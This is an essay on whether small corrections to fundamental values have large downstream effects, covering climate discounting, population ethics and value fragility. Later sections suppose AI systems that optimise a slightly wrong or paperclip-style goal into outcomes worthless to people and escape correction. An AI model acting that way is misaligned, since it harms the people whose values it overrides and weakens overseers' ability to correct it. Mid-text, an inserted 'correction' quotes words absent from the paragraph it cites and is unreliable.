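# Whether small corrections to fundamental values could have large downstream effects

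## The argument and its terms

Fundamental values are the things that a person, an institution or a society cares about for their own sake. Several writers on ethics and the long-run future have argued that because every later choice depends on these values, a slight correction to them could matter more than large changes in wealth, technology or law. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on what "small", "large" and "correction" mean.

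An invented case will help with the definitions. A mutual society in a small town runs a charitable trust, and its charter commits the trustees to spend the income on "the welfare of the members' children". There are 60 such children, and about 3,000 other children in the town. One evening the members vote to strike out two words, which leaves "the welfare of children". The trustees and the income stay the same. But from then on the trustees weigh every application differently, and over the following decades their grants go to different children, schools and clinics. (The case flatters the inference in one respect. A trust has its values in writing and trustees who follow them, whereas most people's values are vague and pull against one another.)

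### Fundamental and derived values

Philosophers usually discuss fundamental values under the name "intrinsic value". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains this as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", and Zimmerman and Bradley's (2025) revision of the entry kept that explanation. These two phrases can mean different things. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) discusses a proposal to reserve "intrinsic" for value that depends on a thing's internal properties, and to use "final" for the value a thing has as an end. For example, a grandmother's ring may matter to its owner as an end because of who wore it, which is not an internal property of the ring.

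A fundamental value is something an agent values for its own sake, which makes the term close in meaning to "final value". The term also covers the agent's rules for weighing such things against one another, such as whether one child's serious illness outweighs ten children's missed schooling. The definition leaves open whether the agent is right to value these things. A derived value is something an agent values because, given what the agent believes about the world, it serves a fundamental value. For example, trustees might favour day schools over boarding schools because they think children do better at day schools.

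The inference concerns fundamental values because people tend to readopt derived ones that are removed. If someone deletes the day-school policy from the trust's files, trustees who still care about children's welfare and still have the evidence about schools will adopt it again. Replying to the online essay *On the fragility of values*, a reader argues similarly that if people value autonomy only as a means, leaving it off a list of their ultimate preferences changes nothing. Someone who lacks a fundamental value has no reason of this kind to restore it.

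A change in factual belief can alter the same choices as a change in values, and the two may look identical from outside. If trustees under the old charter learn that members' children are catching measles from their neighbours, they might pay for a clinic that treats every child in the town, as trustees under the new charter might. But once a vaccine protects the members' children, trustees under the old charter have no reason left to fund the clinic, while trustees under the new one still have 3,000 children to protect. Telling the two changes apart therefore requires asking what the agent would do if its beliefs were different, and a record of past choices may not settle that.

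### What "small" and "large" mean

A correction is small in description if the old and new values, written down, differ by only a few words or a number. Striking two words from a charter is small in this sense. Whether a change is small in description depends partly on the language. If the town's ordinary word for "child" had meant "member's child", the members would have needed a whole new clause to make the same change.

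A change may also be small in the sense that it barely affects present behaviour. For example, if only members' families know that the trust exists in the year of the vote, every application will come from them, and the trustees will make the same grants they would have made without the vote. The difference will appear years later, when a school on the other side of town applies.

Being small in evaluation is a stricter condition, which requires every possible outcome to get almost the same score under the new values as under the old. The members' vote is far from meeting it, because a plan that helps all 3,000 other children scored 0 before the vote and scores 3,000 after it. If the members had instead voted to count each non-member's child as one thousandth of a member's child, no plan's score could have risen by more than 3, compared with the 60 points that the members' children account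 for in total.

*On the fragility of values* relies on this contrast. It concludes that values are "reasonably robust" once somebody has fully specified them as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number), and that the fragility lies in defining them. The robustness follows from arithmetic. If a change moves every outcome's score by at most *e*, up or down, then the outcome with the best new score is at most 2*e* worse, by the old scores, than the old best, however hard anyone searches for the top score. Under the thousandth-weight charter, where scores only rise, and by 3 at most, the limit is 3. But the limit holds only if the change is that small for every outcome. If the town grows to three million children, the same thousandth adds up to 3,000 points, so the change is no longer small in evaluation even though the wording is the same.

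"Large" can also refer either to a large difference in what happens or to a large gain or loss in value. Suppose plan A helps all 60 members' children, and plan B helps 59 of them and the 3,000 others. The trustees choose A under the old charter, by 60 points to 59, but B under the thousandth-weight charter, by 62 to 60. Switching from A to B makes a very large difference in what happens, because 3,000 children receive help they would otherwise have gone without. The change in value is a loss of 1 point by the old charter, a gain of 2 by the thousandth-weight charter, and a gain of 2,999 if all children count equally.

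MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to keep these quantities apart. They take some feature of the world and some event that affects how long the feature lasts, and factor the value that the event adds:

change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Persistence is how long the feature lasts, given the event. Contingency is the share of that time that depends on the event, and significance is the average value per unit of the extra time. Suppose the trust will run for 100 years after the vote, and that without the vote the members would have made the same amendment 30 years later. Then the persistence of open grants is 100 years, their contingency is 0.3, and the value of the vote is 30 times whatever open grants add each year. If the money does just as much good either way, significance is zero and so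 is the product, even though the vote redirected 30 years of grants.

### The five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument has five premises.

1. Dependence: an agent's later choices depend on its fundamental values, so that a change in the values changes at least some of the choices.
2. Amplification: a small difference in fundamental values can grow into a large difference in what happens, or in how good it is.
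3. Persistence: the difference lasts. Later events do not cancel it, and it would not have come about anyway.
4. Access: some process, such as one person's reflection or a group's deliberation, can make the correction.
5. Knowledge: somebody can judge, well enough to act on, what the effects would be and whether the change is a correction at all.

Defenders and critics of the idea do not always have the same conclusion in mind. The modest conclusion is that a small change in fundamental values *could* have large effects. Dependence and amplification are enough to support it, though persistence is also needed if the effects are large only because they add up over a long time. Access and knowledge are not needed. A clerk who accidentally drops two words while retyping the charter redirects the grants as surely as a vote would, provided that nobody notices and the trustees follow the new text.

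Anyone who calls the change a *correction* also claims that it is an improvement by some stated standard. A critic can accept that the clerk's slip had enormous effects and still ask by whose standard they were good.

The ambitious conclusion is that some correction is worth attempting, perhaps ahead of other uses of the same effort. This needs all five premises and a comparison with those other uses. If the founders left no way to amend the charter, the access premise fails, and the members cannot change the wording, however much it matters. If the knowledge premise fails, members may be sure that the wording matters a great deal but unable to tell which wording is better. They then have a reason to be careful but no reason to vote either way. Amplification makes this worse because it magnifies the harm from a small mistake as well as the good from a small correction.

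The knowledge premise does not require certainty. A correction only somewhat more likely to help than to harm might be worth attempting if enough were at stake. It is disputed whether long-run effects can be predicted even that well. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines the objection that they are so hard to predict that the expected value of present actions depends mainly on near-term considerations. The options short of making the correction include deliberately postponing irreversible decisions, which is discussed in *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future. Members unsure about the two words could at least keep the charter open to amendment.

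### A short history of the idea

The recent discussion starts with *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 essay in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. Such a mind, he suggests, would replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time. Yudkowsky does not claim that every omission would be this costly, only that more than one would be. He says that the support for his conclusion is scattered through his earlier posts, so the essay is better evidence of what the claim is than of whether it is true. Even if a small loss would ruin the future, that does not show that a small correction to existing values would greatly improve it. Yudkowsky adds that changing human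 morals for the better "requires a criterion of improvement", which he locates in human brains.

Beckstead (2013) made the positive version of the argument in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He argued that the general course of our descendants' development over millions of years or more matters most in expectation. Most of his discussion concerns the risk of extinction, but he observed that teaching the next generation "slightly better moral values" might also make the whole future better by some fraction, through small and persistent changes in social norms or political systems. On his figures, an expected improvement of one millionth would be large enough to matter. The charter argument requires less, since it can hold for a trust with a century to run, whereas Beckstead's conclusion depends on an astronomically valuable future.

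Beckstead also gave a reason for singling out values. Ordinarily, if people today could fix some future problem, the people alive at the time could fix it too. But if values have changed, those people may not agree that it is a problem. This reason does not seem to me to depend on any appeal to distant galaxies. A later board of trustees would repair a leaking roof without prompting, but a board that cared only about members' children would not see the exclusion of other children as a problem. He conceded that guessing at specific small changes of course was unpromising, and favoured indirect measures such as better education and moral upbringing.

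Tomasik (2013), in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, ranked spreading values above reducing extinction risk. He argued that fewer people worked on it and that values seemed "more malleable and arbitrary" than whether humanity goes extinct. He acknowledged that factors outside anyone's control might still largely determine which values win support. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* states that if there is a chance that humanity's values will at some stage become locked in, improving them beforehand may mean that better values guide people for millions of years.

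William MacAskill popularized the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which likens history to molten glass that people can still shape but that may cool and set. His main historical case is the abolition of slavery. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), he traces the antislavery movement to "a moment of plasticity" in which activists' choices could have sent history in several directions. Reviewers questioned the general lesson. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists as contentious the claims that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that rigidity tends to follow early plasticity. Asterisk's review, *What We Owe The Future*, grants that some attempts to change values have had very long effects, but asks what share of all such attempts succeeded and how anybody could tell in advance, which a single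 famous success cannot show.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century from the value of the future if it does. Suppose the chance is 80% and the surviving future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%. Raising that future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call a future "mostly-great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, and they argue that people are unlikely to reach one by default.

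These figures measure the room for improvement, but they do not show that a small correction to anyone's values would achieve that improvement. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his own approach is doubt about tractability, meaning how much anyone can do to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

*Correction to the text above: in the paragraph that begins "He also gave a reason for singling out values", the words "This seems to me-free of any appeal to distant galaxies:" are a drafting slip and should read "The point holds on a small scale too:".*

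## When a small change in values alters a choice

A change that is small in evaluation costs at most twice the largest shift in any option's score, and the proof takes three lines. Call the old value function *u* and the new one *v*, and suppose that their scores never differ by more than ε on any available option. Let *a* be the best option by *u*, and *b* the best by *v*. Then:

1. *u*(*b*) ≥ *v*(*b*) − ε, because the two scores for *b* differ by at most ε.
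2. *v*(*b*) ≥ *v*(*a*), because *b* is the best option by *v*.
3. *v*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*a*) − ε, because the two scores for *a* differ by at most ε.

Together these give *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*a*) − 2ε, so someone who chooses by *v* loses at most 2ε by *u*. The loss can be as large as 2ε. If *u* gives *a* a score of 10 and *b* a score of 8, while *v* gives both 9, then ε is 1, and anyone who breaks the tie by choosing *b* loses 2.

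The two functions have to use the same scale, since doubling every score in *v* changes no choice but makes ε look very large. ε also has to cover everything the agent is choosing. A trust that loses up to 0.02 on each of 1,000 grants can lose 20 in total, because it is really choosing the whole series, over which the two functions may differ by 10 points.

So the argument can work only if the change is small in its description or in its effect on present behaviour, rather than in how much it alters evaluations.

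*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short online proposal for mathematical work, holds that small changes in values usually have small effects. Suppose a planner wants a village of exactly 500 people and penalizes any other size by the square of its difference from 500. If the target slips to 510, the planner builds for 510, which has a penalty of 100 under the original target, compared with 250,000 for building nothing. The proposal's counterexample is a minus sign in front of the whole formula, which would make the planner aim for whatever size is furthest from 500. The proposal gives no count of cases to support "usually", and its purpose is to find out how often small errors in describing values end badly.

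### Discounting later generations

Economists who study climate change have argued for decades over a number that is small on paper and has large effects on their conclusions. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the value function that most of them use:

*V* = sum over all times *t* of Δ(*t*) × *N*(*t*) × *u*(*c*(*t*))

Here *N* is the number of people alive, *c* is consumption per person, and *u* is the wellbeing a person gets from it. Δ is the weight given to wellbeing at time *t*. Someone who gives all generations equal weight sets Δ to 1 throughout. Someone with a constant pure time preference of δ a year sets it to *e*^(−δ*t*), which shrinks as *t* grows.

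Most cost-benefit work deals in money or goods, and for these there is a second reason to discount. Later people will probably be richer, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists describe how quickly the benefit falls with a number η. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much; if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. When consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, the value of an extra pound falls by a factor of *e*^(−η*gt*) over *t* years. Multiplying by the weight for pure time preference gives *e*^(−(δ + η*g*)*t*), so the discount rate on goods is

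*r* = δ + η*g*

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey. Growth is a matter of fact, the choice of η is partly ethical, and δ measures only how much less later people's wellbeing counts.

The best-known dispute about δ followed the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. It called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, traced that conclusion mainly to the Review's discounting. Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which give a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus's own climate model, DICE, also had an η of 1, but its δ began at 3% and declined to about 1% over 300 years. (Stern justified even the 0.1% only by the chance that humanity will not survive, so strictly it is a belief about the world and his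 pure time preference is zero.)

Suppose that Stern's δ rises to 1.5%, a figure within the range of Nordhaus's, and nothing else changes.

| Years ahead | Weight at 0.1% | Weight at 1.5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.861 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.223 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.819 | 0.050 | 16 |
| 500 | 0.607 | 0.00055 | 1,100 |

The change hardly affects decisions about the next few years, but it can reverse decisions with effects a century away. Suppose a measure lowers people's wellbeing today by 1 unit and spares people a century from now a loss of 3 units. The later benefit counts as 2.7 units at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, so the measure is worth taking, but only 0.67 at 1.5%, so it isn't. The two functions differ by about 2 units on this option, twice the loss people bear today, so the 2ε limit is too loose to be reassuring.

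Nordhaus thought this sensitivity discredited the lower rate. He imagined scientists discovering a fault in the climate system that would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On the Review's assumptions, it would be worth giving up 15% of a year's world consumption now, about $7 trillion, to remove the fault. If there were only a 10% chance that the fault existed, insurance against it would still be worth almost 2% of current income, compared with 0.0002% at conventional rates. He called the first result "completely absurd" and complained that near-zero discounting puts present decisions on a "hair-trigger". This is a serious objection to Stern's values, but it doesn't count against the dependence premise, because Nordhaus is objecting that these values would change what people do.

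### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the harm, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The choice of discount rate has most often affected official decisions through this estimate.

When Nordhaus ran DICE with his usual assumptions, the best carbon price for 2005 was $17.12 per ton of carbon. Setting δ to 0.1% and changing nothing else raised it to $159. The best cut in emissions rose to 50% in 2015, whereas in the original run it was only 14% even in 2050. The Review's figure was $311, so the discount rate accounts for much of the disagreement but probably not all of it. (A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so these prices are not comparable with the ones below.)

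Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, also varies only the rate of pure time preference, δ. The agency's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* recommends a cost of €990 a tonne for emissions in 2025 if all generations count equally, and €345 if δ is 1%. It advises anyone who uses one figure to test the result with the other. The 2026 figures in the agency's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026) are €1,000 and €350. With equal weights, the agency's *Climate action pays off* puts the worldwide damage from Germany's 2024 emissions at €647 billion. If that total shrinks in the same proportion as the cost per tonne, it would be roughly €225 billion at a δ of 1%.

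One percentage point therefore changes the German estimate by a factor of almost three. But the agency says its model omits or only partly covers harms such as tipping points, conflict and lost biodiversity. It thinks including them would probably raise the estimates at least tenfold, so gaps in factual knowledge may matter more here than the disagreement about values.

American estimates vary the whole discount rate *r*, so they mix δ with assumptions about growth and η. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the Environmental Protection Agency's most recent figures for 2020 emissions: $120 a tonne at 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. Four years before the agency prepared those figures, it had used a range of $1 to $8, according to Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The lower number came from a 7% rate and the higher from 3%. Discounting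 explains only part of the gap between the two sets, because the earlier one also left out all harm outside the United States. (That is much the same edit as the two words in the charter, in reverse.)

The Congressional Research Service reports that the low figures "played a role" in several decisions to repeal or weaken regulations. This is some evidence that such numbers affect what governments do, though an administration that wanted to repeal the rules might have done so anyway.

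The United States government has since largely abandoned the exercise. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the group of agencies that produced common estimates and withdrew its work. That May, Clark (2025), then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Clark's stated reason was that the estimates are uncertain, partly because of the choice of discount rate. Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* also describes federal use as over. Uncertainty about the right weight is a real problem, but leaving this harm out of a sum of money costs and benefits gives the same total as valuing it at zero.

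### Whether the change is small, and whether markets should decide it

One could object that a change of 1.4 percentage points isn't small, since it multiplies Stern's δ by fifteen, from 0.1% to 1.5%. A benefit loses half its weight in 693 years at the lower rate and in 46 years at the higher. If wellbeing stayed at today's level forever, the entire future would count the same as 1,000 years like this one at the lower rate and 67 at the higher.

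This reply is largely right. The change is small when stated as a percentage, and it has little effect on next year's choices, but someone who heard it described by its half-lives would hardly call it slight. A more modest change, from 0.1% to 0.2%, makes a difference of only a factor of 1.6 at 500 years, though the factor reaches 1,000 after about 6,900 years. Small differences in δ can therefore have arbitrarily large effects, but only for an agent whose choices affect a sufficiently distant future.

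Nordhaus mainly objects that δ and η should together match what people do in markets. If capital returns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%, then an η of 1 requires a δ of 3%, while a δ of zero requires an η of 2.5. On this view, Stern could not lower δ without raising η. When Nordhaus kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25 to fit the economic data, the carbon price fell from $159 to $19.55, close to its original level. In *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, Newell, Pizer and Prest similarly choose the two parameters to match evidence on interest rates and uncertain growth.

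Part of this objection holds whatever one's values are. A fund earning 5% turns $1 into about $130 over a century, while a climate project returning 2% turns it into about $7. Even someone with no time preference should choose the fund if two large factual conditions hold: the money reaches the same future people, and it can make up for the climate damage they suffer.

Market returns do not settle how much the present should give up for the future. With Stern's parameters, DICE recommended nearly doubling the world's net savings rate, which would cut consumption by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. Nordhaus meant this as another reason to reject those parameters. It also suggests that the change in values would still matter if money moved from climate policy to ordinary investment, because it would then affect how much people should save. A rule that present behaviour should fix the weight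 of later generations is itself a way of weighing them, which people can accept or reject. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (Beckerman and Hepburn, 2007) defends discounting on the ethical ground that people may care more about those closer to them, but whether that defence is right is a separate question from whether the choice of δ matters.

Assumptions about interest rates can matter even more than δ. According to a 2011 news item from the Santa Fe Institute, John Geanakoplos and Doyne Farmer argue that real rates fluctuate, and that accounting for this could make a benefit 500 years away a million times more valuable than a constant rate implies. For example, suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% for the whole period. The expected weight at 500 years is then about 1.6 million times the weight at a steady 4%, because almost all of it comes from the 1% case.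 By comparison, raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% changed the weight at that distance by a factor of 1,100.

### How many people there should be

Greaves points out that the discounting formula takes population size as given. But some choices affect how many people will ever live, and comparing their results requires a view on what an additional life is worth.

On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount *c*, the critical level, for each person, so *N* people with wellbeing *w* each have a total value of *N*(*w* − *c*). A life at the critical level adds nothing, and one below it makes the world worse even if the person is glad to be alive. Setting *c* to zero gives the total view.

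Suppose one population has 10 billion people at a wellbeing of 10, and another has 100 billion at a wellbeing of 2. The table gives the value of each population in billions of units.

| Critical level *c* | 10 billion at 10 | 100 billion at 2 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | Larger |
| 1.10 | 89.0 | 90.0 | Larger |
| 1.12 | 88.8 | 88.0 | Smaller |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | Smaller |

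The ranking flips where 100 − 10*c* equals 200 − 100*c*, at a *c* of about 1.11. Someone who moves from 1.10 to 1.12 will choose a world with 90 billion fewer people. Yet that world is only 1 unit in 90 worse by the old standard and 0.8 in 88 better by the new one. Such a small change reverses the choice because the two populations were almost equally good to begin with.

Such flips can still matter. Each unit in the table stands for a billion units of wellbeing, so the loss of 1 is as bad, by the old standard, as the absence of about 112 million people with a wellbeing of 10. A loss can be a small share of what is at stake and still exceed anything else the person choosing could affect. Beckstead's claim that an improvement of one millionth would be enough relies on the same point.

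The percentage of value lost need not stay small either. Changing *c* by 0.02 changes a population's value by 0.02 for every person in it, so the total change is small only if no available population is very large. Larger changes in *c* also lose more value. Someone who holds the total view but acts on a *c* of 2 will choose the smaller population and lose half the value available. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes the most extreme form of this disagreement. On the total view, a small population of people with excellent lives may miss out on almost all achievable value, while on a critical-level view, a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might be worse than nothing.

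### Reweighting a good and leaving one out

Misjudging how much something matters can do much less harm than forgetting that it matters. For example, a society might divide 100 units of resources among ten goods, such as health, friendship and knowledge. If the value of the result is the product of the ten amounts, each raised to the power 0.1, the best plan gives every good 10 units, for a value of 10.

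If the weight of one good rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and the other nine weights shrink in proportion, they fall to about 0.094 each. With this kind of formula, each good's best share of the budget equals its weight, so the favoured good gets 15 units and the others get 9.44 each. Under the original weights, this split is worth 15^0.1 × 9.44^0.9, or 9.89, a loss of about 1%. The loss is small because, at the even split, the last unit spent on each good adds the same value, so moving the first few units loses almost nothing. Moving 10 units instead of 5 raises the loss to 3.6%.

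This is much better than the 2ε limit guarantees. On some lopsided plans the old and new scores differ by 1.65, so the limit would allow a loss of 3.3. But nobody would choose those plans under either set of weights.

Leaving one good out, by contrast, reduces the value to zero by the original formula, because the planners spend 11.1 units on each of the other nine goods and nothing on the tenth. Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom involves an omission of this sort, and deleting one item from a list of ten is about as simple to describe as a change can be. Extreme underweighting does far less harm. If the tenth good keeps a weight of one ten-thousandth, it gets 0.01 units, and the society still achieves 55% of the best value.

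All this depends on multiplying the goods together. If value were instead the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, leaving one out would reduce it by about 5%, since more of the others could nearly make up for it. Some of an omitted good may also still appear, as when friendships form without anyone budgeting for them. If 0.1 units of the tenth good appeared unplanned, the society in the multiplicative case would keep 69% of the value.

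Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is plausible to model how good the future will be by multiplying several factors together. They treat each factor as a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03, and even a future better than three quarters of the others scores just 0.034. They describe someone whose life is excellent apart from chronic pain or severe depression, and suggest that this person's wellbeing may be closer to the median than to that of the best lives. The example supports the idea that other goods cannot fully compensate for a serious lack, but not that value falls to zero, since few people would say that chronic pain makes friendship and knowledge worthless. How much value is lost when a good is missing depends on how close that good is to being indispensable, and Moorhouse and MacAskill assume an answer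 to that when they multiply the factors.

### Choices that stay the same

Many choices do not depend on these disagreements. If doctors cure a painful disease in people who are already alive, *N* does not change, so raising *w* by 1 adds *N* to the total whatever *c* is. If the benefit comes next year, someone with a δ of 0.1% and someone with a δ of 1.5% will value it almost equally.

The main theories of wellbeing also agree about such cases. Hedonists think how well a life goes depends only on good and bad experiences, preference theorists think it depends on getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists think goods such as knowledge and friendship count in their own right. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that all three theories currently give fairly similar advice, because money, education and health help people get most of what is good according to any of them. A health ministry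 could change its theory of wellbeing without having to change most of its vaccination programme.

People who agree that health is worth improving can still disagree about whose health to improve and what to give up for it. The trustees under the old charter would vaccinate only the members' children. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the agreement depends on present circumstances, in which the same few means are useful for most goals. A civilisation able to design new kinds of mind could create beings that live in constant bliss but know nothing and have no friends. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist would disagree sharply about whether to fill the world with them.

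## Value fragility under strong optimisation

If the value of a plan is the product of ten goods, planners who leave one off their list and keep strictly to that list will produce a plan worth nothing. Yudkowsky thinks several human values are indispensable in this way. Besides the mind that never gets bored, *Value is Fragile* describes one that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether those feelings match anything outside it. Such a mind would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without having done either. He also imagines a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he is not sure that this is possible. *In Praise of Boredom* makes a slightly weaker claim, that losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness would mean losing "most of the expected value of the Future".

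He also uses the example of a phone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach a person who is 90% like the friend they meant to call. A reader commenting on *Value is Fragile* replies that people can write a number down digit by digit fairly reliably, and more reliably if the listener can ask for corrections. The analogy therefore suits a caller who has only one attempt.

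Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent mind need not dislike repetition. An efficient agent tries new things only while the search is likely to turn up something better, and then repeats the best thing it has found. Such an agent values novelty only as a means, whereas humans get bored and want novelty even when further search is unlikely to help. A value that is only a means can be rebuilt from the aim it serves. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue ranked positions with a function of 8,000 parts, which its designers wanted only as a means to winning. Anyone who knew that aim could throw the function away and build an equivalent. But if people value friendship and novelty for their own sake, there is no further aim from which to rebuild those values.

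### Measures that come apart at the extremes

In 2024 the philosopher Carlsmith wrote that the lesson readers tend to take from Yudkowsky is that "extreme optimization for a slightly-wrong utility function" usually leads somewhere worthless or horrible. This lesson applies to any two slightly different value systems, human or not. Pursuing either one hard enough should produce a poor result by the other's standards. Whether people would come to agree after reflection is a separate question.

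The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose Ann and Ben both score plans, their scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If Ann picks her favourite of ten plans, it will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean by her scores and 1.39 by Ben's. If she picks from a million plans, the averages are 4.86 and 4.38. In both cases, Ben gets a tenth less on average than he would from his own favourite. As long as the correlation holds, searching harder does not make Ann's choice bad for Ben.

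A collapse requires the correlation to fail among the highest-scoring plans. Suppose Ann's score equals Ben's for almost every plan, but is 100 to 1,000 points too high for one plan in a million. Ann will almost never encounter such an error among ten plans, but she will encounter about ten among ten million. She will then choose the plan with the largest error, because the plans' true scores differ by only a few points. By Ben's scores, her choice will on average be about as good as a plan drawn at random. Carlsmith describes the same result in general terms, but adds that the argument is not airtight and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

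Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest one reason it might. Theories of wellbeing become popular by matching people's intuitions about familiar cases, and many different theories can match the same cases, just as many curves can pass through the same points. For example, the formulas *x* and *x* − 0.001 × *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) are equal at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and differ by at most 0.001 in between. At 10 they give 10 and 4.96, and at 100 they give 100 and about −94,000. The 2ε limit still holds, but ε is 0.001 if someone's options stop at 3 and about 94,000 if they run to 100.

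Hedonist and preference-satisfaction theories of wellbeing both favour good health today, but they may favour very different outcomes under strong optimisation. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that lives designed for bliss alone might contain hardly any preferences. Someone who cares only about satisfied preferences might instead design a mind whose one intense wish is for a certain stone to stay where it is, even if the mind felt nothing when the wish came true.

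Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes, but further on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. However, theories such as hedonism and preference satisfaction are close only in how people who hold them now behave, not in what the theories count as good.

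### Deleting a value and altering one

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are, as Carlsmith puts it, "pretty specific sorts" of slight difference, because each deletes a whole value. In her analogy, someone describing a face from scratch might forget to mention nostrils, whereas a machine that has learned from thousands of photographs might get the proportions a little wrong but would be unlikely to leave the nostrils out. The ten-goods example supports her, since altering a weight reduced the value by 1% while deleting a good eliminated all of it. A reader of *Value is Fragile* similarly argues that if a tower fell after losing one of its four main beams, this would show how important each beam is, not that the tower is fragile.

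Yudkowsky does sometimes make the broader claim about small alterations, which the boredom example doesn't support. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that its value "falls off rapidly" as someone begins to mutate it. These changes are small in description, but a one-byte change can put a minus sign in front of a formula.

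A better reply to Grace is that recognising ordinary faces is easier than finding the best one. When researchers search without restriction for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition system, they tend to get noisy, unrecognisable patterns. This can happen even if the system is accurate on photographs, because the search leads away from them. It shows that accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence about the extremes, but not that learned values would fail in the same way.

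Some small changes to values would lose little value even under extreme optimisation. Suppose two hedonists disagree about which of two pleasures is better. The first thinks a unit of energy produces 100 points of value if it goes to pleasure A and 99 if it goes to pleasure B, and the second reverses the figures. Each would fill the universe with a different pleasure, and each would think the other's universe had lost 1% of the possible value. The first would think nearly all the value had been lost only if they scored B at something like 1. Carlsmith wonders whether classical utilitarians might split on reflection into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each regarding the others' universe as nearly worthless. Whether this would happen depends on how steeply value falls away from the best use of resources, and Grace's objection is strongest if it falls gradually.

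Grace also doubts that a mistake would be final. If people can keep adjusting a system after they start to rely on it, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than it gains influence.

### How hard the search must be, and how many are searching

Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky generally assumes extreme optimisation of some kind will drive the future unless civilisation collapses or people actively coordinate to prevent it. Some conflicts of value matter even under much weaker optimisation. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, the usual example, leaves little for anyone else even if it pursues that goal half-heartedly. But that goal is far from human values, and when a machine's values are nearly right, a moderate search tends to stay among plans that its values and the right ones rate alike.

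Ann could exploit this by picking at random from the best 1% of her ten million plans. Her chance of choosing one of the ten misjudged plans would fall from near certainty to 1 in 10,000. But her choice would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean by Ben's scores, while the best available plan would be at about 5.3. Picking at random in this way is worthwhile only for someone who suspects that their scores contain large errors.

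It's also uncertain how closely any real agent fits this picture. People often keep promises and follow rules without asking which act would produce the most value, and many of their wants can be fully satisfied. Someone who would be content with a house and a garden has no use for a galaxy, and so interferes less with what other people want to do with it.

A commenter on *Value is Fragile* agrees that relentless pursuit of imprecise values would produce a dull universe, but thinks this could happen only if one agent gained an overwhelming and lasting advantage over all others. But competition does not obviously help. If ten agents divide the universe and each fills a tenth of it with something Ben considers worthless, he is no better off than if one agent had taken everything. He gains from the division if one of the ten shares his values, or if they have to bargain with people who do.

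Taken to its logical conclusion, value fragility implies that everyone is a threat to everyone else. Carlsmith points out that people couldn't safely trust even their later selves, whose values might have changed after they read a book or fell in love. He rejects this conclusion and thinks that many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip-maker would. But he doubts that shared biology guarantees agreement about values. Some of his friends think endlessly repeated bliss would be fine, while Yudkowsky gives it as an example of lost value.

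### How good most futures would be

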